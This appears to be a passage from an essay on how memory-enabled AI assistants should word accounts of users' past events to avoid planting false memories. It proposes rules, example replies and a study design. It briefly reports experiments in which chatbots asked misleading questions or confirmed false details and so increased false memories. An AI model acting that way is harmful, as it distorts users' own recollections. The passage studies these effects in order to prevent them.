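An assistant doesn't always have to name its source in the sentence. REMORA shows the source beside the answer, because Jawaid and colleagues think evidence that takes three taps to reach is effectively missing. A link is enough for a quotation but not for a paraphrase, because the user would have to open the message and compare the two to find out which words are the assistant's.

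### Ten rules

The following rules are for replies about events in the user's life. They are based on findings described earlier, but hardly any of those experiments tested these rules in a conversation with an assistant.

| Rule | Reason | Closest test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the user's account first if their own memory is the point | Open questions help witnesses recall more | A chatbot with a witness protocol, which made no clear difference to scores among 28 people |
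| Give the date and source | People make fewer errors when they consider where a detail came from | A display of sources, which improved judgements of facts but did not involve memories |
| Quote the user's words | People often accept altered versions of their own answers | None |
| Mark summaries and inferences | Warnings just before a test greatly reduce the misinformation effect | General AI labels, with little or no benefit |
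| Ask no question that presumes a detail | The stop-sign question misled people about the sign | Misleading questions from a scripted chatbot, which increased false memories |
| Add no sensory colour | People take vividness as a sign of a real memory | None |
| Don't praise or confirm an unverified recollection | Praise made mistaken witnesses remember being more certain | A chatbot that confirmed and repeated false details, which did more harm than the scripted one |
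| Admit when there is no record | People who have forgotten a detail often accept a suggested one | None with results so far |
| Offer the original message | People's stories about their own lives change even without suggestion | Video footage, which helped people resist errors in an AI-written report |
| Don't store an echoed answer as independent evidence | One guess can become two notes that seem to agree | Models that received their own text as input, which repeated false claims |

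### The November reply, rewritten

Suppose the user sent the message about the dinner on 14 March and the assistant can still find it. In November, the user asks what happened that night with Priya. The original reply was "You fell out with Priya over a loan she hadn't repaid, and you left the dinner at the harbour early."

A better assistant could start with "I have a short message you sent me about that evening. Would you like to read it now, or tell me first what you remember?" This reveals nothing about what happened that evening, and a user who only wants the answer can read the message right away. "Do you remember how the argument over the loan started?" also invites the user to remember, but it mentions the argument and the loan before the user has recalled either.

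If the user replies that they remember the harbour and being angry, but not why, the assistant could write: "On 14 March you wrote, 'dinner with Priya at the harbour, argued about money, left early'. You didn't mention what the money was for or who left." This has 27 words, seven more than the original.

The date is when the user wrote the message. That might have been the morning after the dinner, so "on 14 March you had dinner with Priya" would be an inference. The assistant also says "argued" again instead of "fell out", puts the dinner first again, and no longer claims to know who left. The second sentence identifies the gaps, so that the user doesn't fill them without noticing.

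The better reply leaves out the loan. Writing "I guessed that it was about a loan" would be honest, but it would introduce a detail the user may never have read. An inference that doesn't help answer the question is better left out. The assistant should still replace its bad note with the user's words and keep the change visible on the page where users review their memories.

But if the user has already read about the loan, the assistant should say that it was a guess: "Last week I told you the argument was over a loan. I guessed that from the word 'money'. You never mentioned a loan." The evidence on undoing false memories suggests that a vague apology for possible errors would help much less.

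The rest of the conversation has its own risks:

| Purpose | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more | "How did you feel when she refused to pay?" | "What else do you remember?" |
| Showing sympathy | "Walking home alone along that cold harbour must have been awful." | "I'm sorry. It sounds as if you were really angry." |
| Responding when the user thinks it was about the restaurant bill | "That makes sense, and it fits what you told me in March." | "It could have been. In March you only wrote 'money'." |
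| Mentioning related evidence | "It was about the restaurant bill." | "In April you wrote that you still owed Priya for a meal. I don't know whether it was the same one." |
| Saving the user's answer | "The argument with Priya was about the restaurant bill." | "20 November, after rereading the March message: user thinks it may have been about the bill." |

The poor question presumes that Priya owed money and refused to pay it. The poor attempt at sympathy adds a walk, solitude and cold weather, all of which the user might later picture.

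"It fits what you told me in March" is true, but it would be just as true of a loan.

The better wording for the April message presents both pieces of evidence without saying whether they are connected. The better note records the user's doubt and what they had just read, so the assistant won't later mistake their answer for something they remembered on their own.

### If the user and the record disagree

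Suppose the user says the dinner was at Priya's flat. The assistant shouldn't insist that it was at the harbour. The user may have made a mistake in March, and people sometimes stop believing true memories when someone disputes them. The assistant also shouldn't reply, "You're right, sorry, it was at her flat", because its only evidence for the flat is what the user has just said.

The assistant could reply, "In March you wrote that it was at the harbour. I can't tell which is right, so I'll keep that message and add that you now remember her flat." Jawaid and colleagues treat corrections similarly. When a user corrects a name that REMORA misheard, REMORA uses the new name in its answers but keeps the old version.

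Reconsider's first check has the model replace an old record when the user gives an update. That is right for preferences, since someone who used to hate fish may like it now, but it doesn't quite work for past events. The place where two people had dinner in March can't change, so a new account of it is a second piece of evidence and shouldn't erase the first.

If the user rejects something the assistant inferred, the assistant should accept the correction immediately. When the user says there was no loan, the assistant has only its own inference to suggest otherwise. It should delete its note about the loan and any later notes that depend on it.

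### If the user asks for a guess

People do ask chatbots to fill gaps in their memory. Zhou and colleagues report that in the experiment with the robbery video, some users of ordinary GPT asked it for details they might have missed, and others treated it as a memory coach. GPT hadn't seen the video. An assistant that knows about the dinner only from an eleven-word message is in nearly the same position.

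If the user asks, "What do you think we were arguing about?", the assistant should first search for other messages. Offering possibilities can be better than refusing to guess. In one of Guo and colleagues' scenarios, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the notes mentioned two worries, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and named neither. Both judges preferred the reply that offered both worries as possibilities, because the user had mentioned them before.

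An assistant may also make guesses that no record supports. In another scenario, GPT helped a user work out which old habit they were falling back into. The reply written under the brief rules included suggestions that weren't in the notes, such as a fear of bothering others. One judge found these suggestions useful and the other thought them unsupported. For past events, the second judge's caution seems wiser, because the user might later mistake a suggestion for a memory.

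So the assistant might answer, "I found nothing else about that evening, and anything I suggested would be made up. Priya might remember, or your bank statement might show what you paid for." Offering several guesses instead of one, to show that none is certain, could make several false details familiar. Nobody seems to have tested whether it protects people from false memories.

A user may want the assistant to invent details for a short story or a scene in a memoir. The assistant can do this if it marks the invented parts in the text itself and doesn't save them as facts about the user. A label that appears only in the chat would be lost when the user copied the text into another document.

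### If the user asks about their childhood

A user might ask, "Did I really get lost in a shop when I was five?" The assistant almost certainly has no record from that time. Anything it has stored about it is something the user told it as an adult, so a plain yes would only repeat the user's own belief.

A better reply would be: "I don't have anything from when you were five. In June you told me that your mother tells this story, and that's all I know about it." This directs the user to their mother, who may have been there, and reminds them that they might know the event only from a family story. She could be wrong too, so the assistant shouldn't present her version as proof.

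The assistant's wording matters more when the subject is abuse. If a user describes anxiety and asks whether something must have happened to them as a child, the assistant shouldn't treat the anxiety as evidence of abuse, suggest an event or ask them to picture their old bedroom. It also shouldn't tell them that memories of abuse are usually false.

The assistant could write: "I can't tell from what you've told me whether anything happened. Anxiety has many possible causes. I'd still like to hear what it's been like lately, if you want to talk about it." The user can get help with the anxiety without settling whether anything happened. If they want therapy, the assistant can recommend a qualified therapist who won't press them to search for memories. If they describe something they already remember, the assistant can listen, take it seriously and let them supply the details.

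### When a plain answer is better

Someone who asks when their flight leaves wants to read "14:35 from Terminal 2", with a link to the booking. The assistant should check whether the airline has changed the time, because that helps the user more than hedging the answer.

Hedging every detail also hides which ones are uncertain. If the assistant writes that the user "may have" gone to the harbour, "may have" argued and "may have" mentioned a loan, the user can't tell that only the loan was a guess. They may start to doubt the true details or stop noticing the hedges. A quotation with one clearly marked gap gives them more information in fewer words.

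People with memory difficulties may need short answers more than others do. The ten who tried REMORA found them easier to understand than long ones. Asking someone with dementia to say what they remember before the assistant answers could distress them, and they may remember too little for it to help. It would be better to give them the recorded words and the date, and say who spoke.

As a rule of thumb, an assistant can answer directly when the user needs a fact in order to do something and a reliable record contains it. It should follow the fuller rules when the user is trying to understand or relive something, when the event is old, or when the answer could change how the user sees another person. A question about why a friendship ended meets all three conditions.

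### What the companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers some of this. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has a section on context, including memories. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that models should not mention context "merely because it is available". They should distinguish what a user stated from what the model inferred, and should not claim to have stored or deleted something unless they know they have. If a matter is unclear or sensitive, they should state their assumption or ask.

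OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an earlier update, in August, that clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about the models' limits. Both subjects matter when a user asks about a loan that may never have existed, but the notes give no further detail.

These principles agree with several of the ten rules but have a different purpose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the section is about using memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A model choosing a restaurant can do this without describing the past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up the advice as integrating context "silently or naturally" where possible. This advice is better suited to choosing a restaurant than to recounting a quarrel.

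KIberblick also reports that models should answer fully and correctly if users ask how they used context. But a user who doesn't suspect that "loan" was a guess has no reason to ask. A model could also keep track of what it inferred and still state it confidently, unless it has to show in its reply which details it inferred.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The examples KIberblick describes are fairly easy. A model should not reveal a user's pregnancy in a message to her colleagues, and it should check before paying a bill if the bank details have changed. A harder case would be a user who now remembers a dinner as being in a different place. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

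In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. That could help in cases no rule anticipated, but honesty alone won't prevent the mistake about the loan. Even a sincere model would repeat the mistake if its notes included it without marking it as a guess.

Anthropic publishes the main instructions it gives Claude on a page called *System Prompts*. When the software developer Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the page, Claude replied that the page omits separate instructions it receives for features such as memory and searching past chats. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how Anthropic tells Claude to word a memory.

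Anthropic's clearest published instructions on this subject are for other companies' assistants. People who switch to Claude can paste a prompt into their old assistant to export its memories. The prompt, which Willison (2026) reprinted, tells the assistant to date each entry, to use the user's words "verbatim where possible", and not to summarise, group or omit anything. These are good rules for replies too. But if the user said "money" and the assistant kept only "user fell out with Priya over a loan", it can't quote the user's original word.

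Google's demonstration of its import tool shows a different kind of record. In the pasted text, the record is called "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a text contains more of a system's interpretation of what the person meant than of what the person said. Google doesn't appear to have published rules for how Gemini should word a memory.

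Wording will matter more as assistants start to describe the past without being asked. Claude's monthly recap, Reflect, left its test phase on 24 November 2026 and is available to free and paying users who have memory switched on, according to Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*. In any recap of events from someone's month, the assistant can't wait for the person's own account of each one, so it would have to rely more on dates, quotations and links.

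### How to test the rules

The rules against presuming details and confirming guesses have the most support from experiments with chatbots, though those chatbots were instructed to mislead people. The rules about quoting the user, marking inferences and avoiding sensory detail are inferred from older psychology. The rule about echoed answers is mainly good record-keeping. Nobody has tested the ten rules together. Asking for the user's account first could backfire, since recalling an event sometimes makes people more open to later suggestions.

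The experiment suggested earlier could test the two rules that would change conversations most. For two weeks, volunteers would tell an assistant about small events such as lunches and errands. Where possible, they would also send the researchers a photograph or receipt that the assistant wouldn't see. Six months later, one of the assistant's descriptions of these events would contain a false detail, such as soup instead of a sandwich.

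The researchers would divide the volunteers at random into four groups:

| | Assistant answers immediately | Assistant invites the person's account first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, confident wording | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Quotes and dates the original, and marks its own additions | Group 3 | Group 4 |

A week after that, an interviewer who didn't know who was in which group would ask each volunteer to describe the events freely. The interviewer would then ask about particular details, including whether the volunteer believed them, could remember them, and knew where they came from. They would also ask about events the assistant had never mentioned, to see how much people's accounts change without any suggestion. True details matter as well, because careful wording would not be worth using if it made people doubt what they remembered correctly.

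Suppose 20% of people accept the false detail after plain wording, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 10%. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of people needed on each side is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

Four groups of 100 would be enough, because each wording and each opening would go to half of all the volunteers. If a third dropped out over six months, the researchers would have to recruit about 600 people. Testing whether the two rules work better together would take roughly four times as many.

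The volunteers would need to know from the start that the assistant might make mistakes, which could make them more careful than ordinary users. At the end, the researchers would tell each person which detail was false. They couldn't invent a quarrel or an illness for ethical reasons, so the results would apply more directly to memories of minor events, such as lunches, than to memories of friendships.

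The trial should also measure how long people spend reading the replies, how annoying they find them, and whether they would switch off the careful wording. If asking people for their own accounts increased false memories, assistants should stop asking. If most people switched off the quotations and dates, assistants would need to present them less intrusively.
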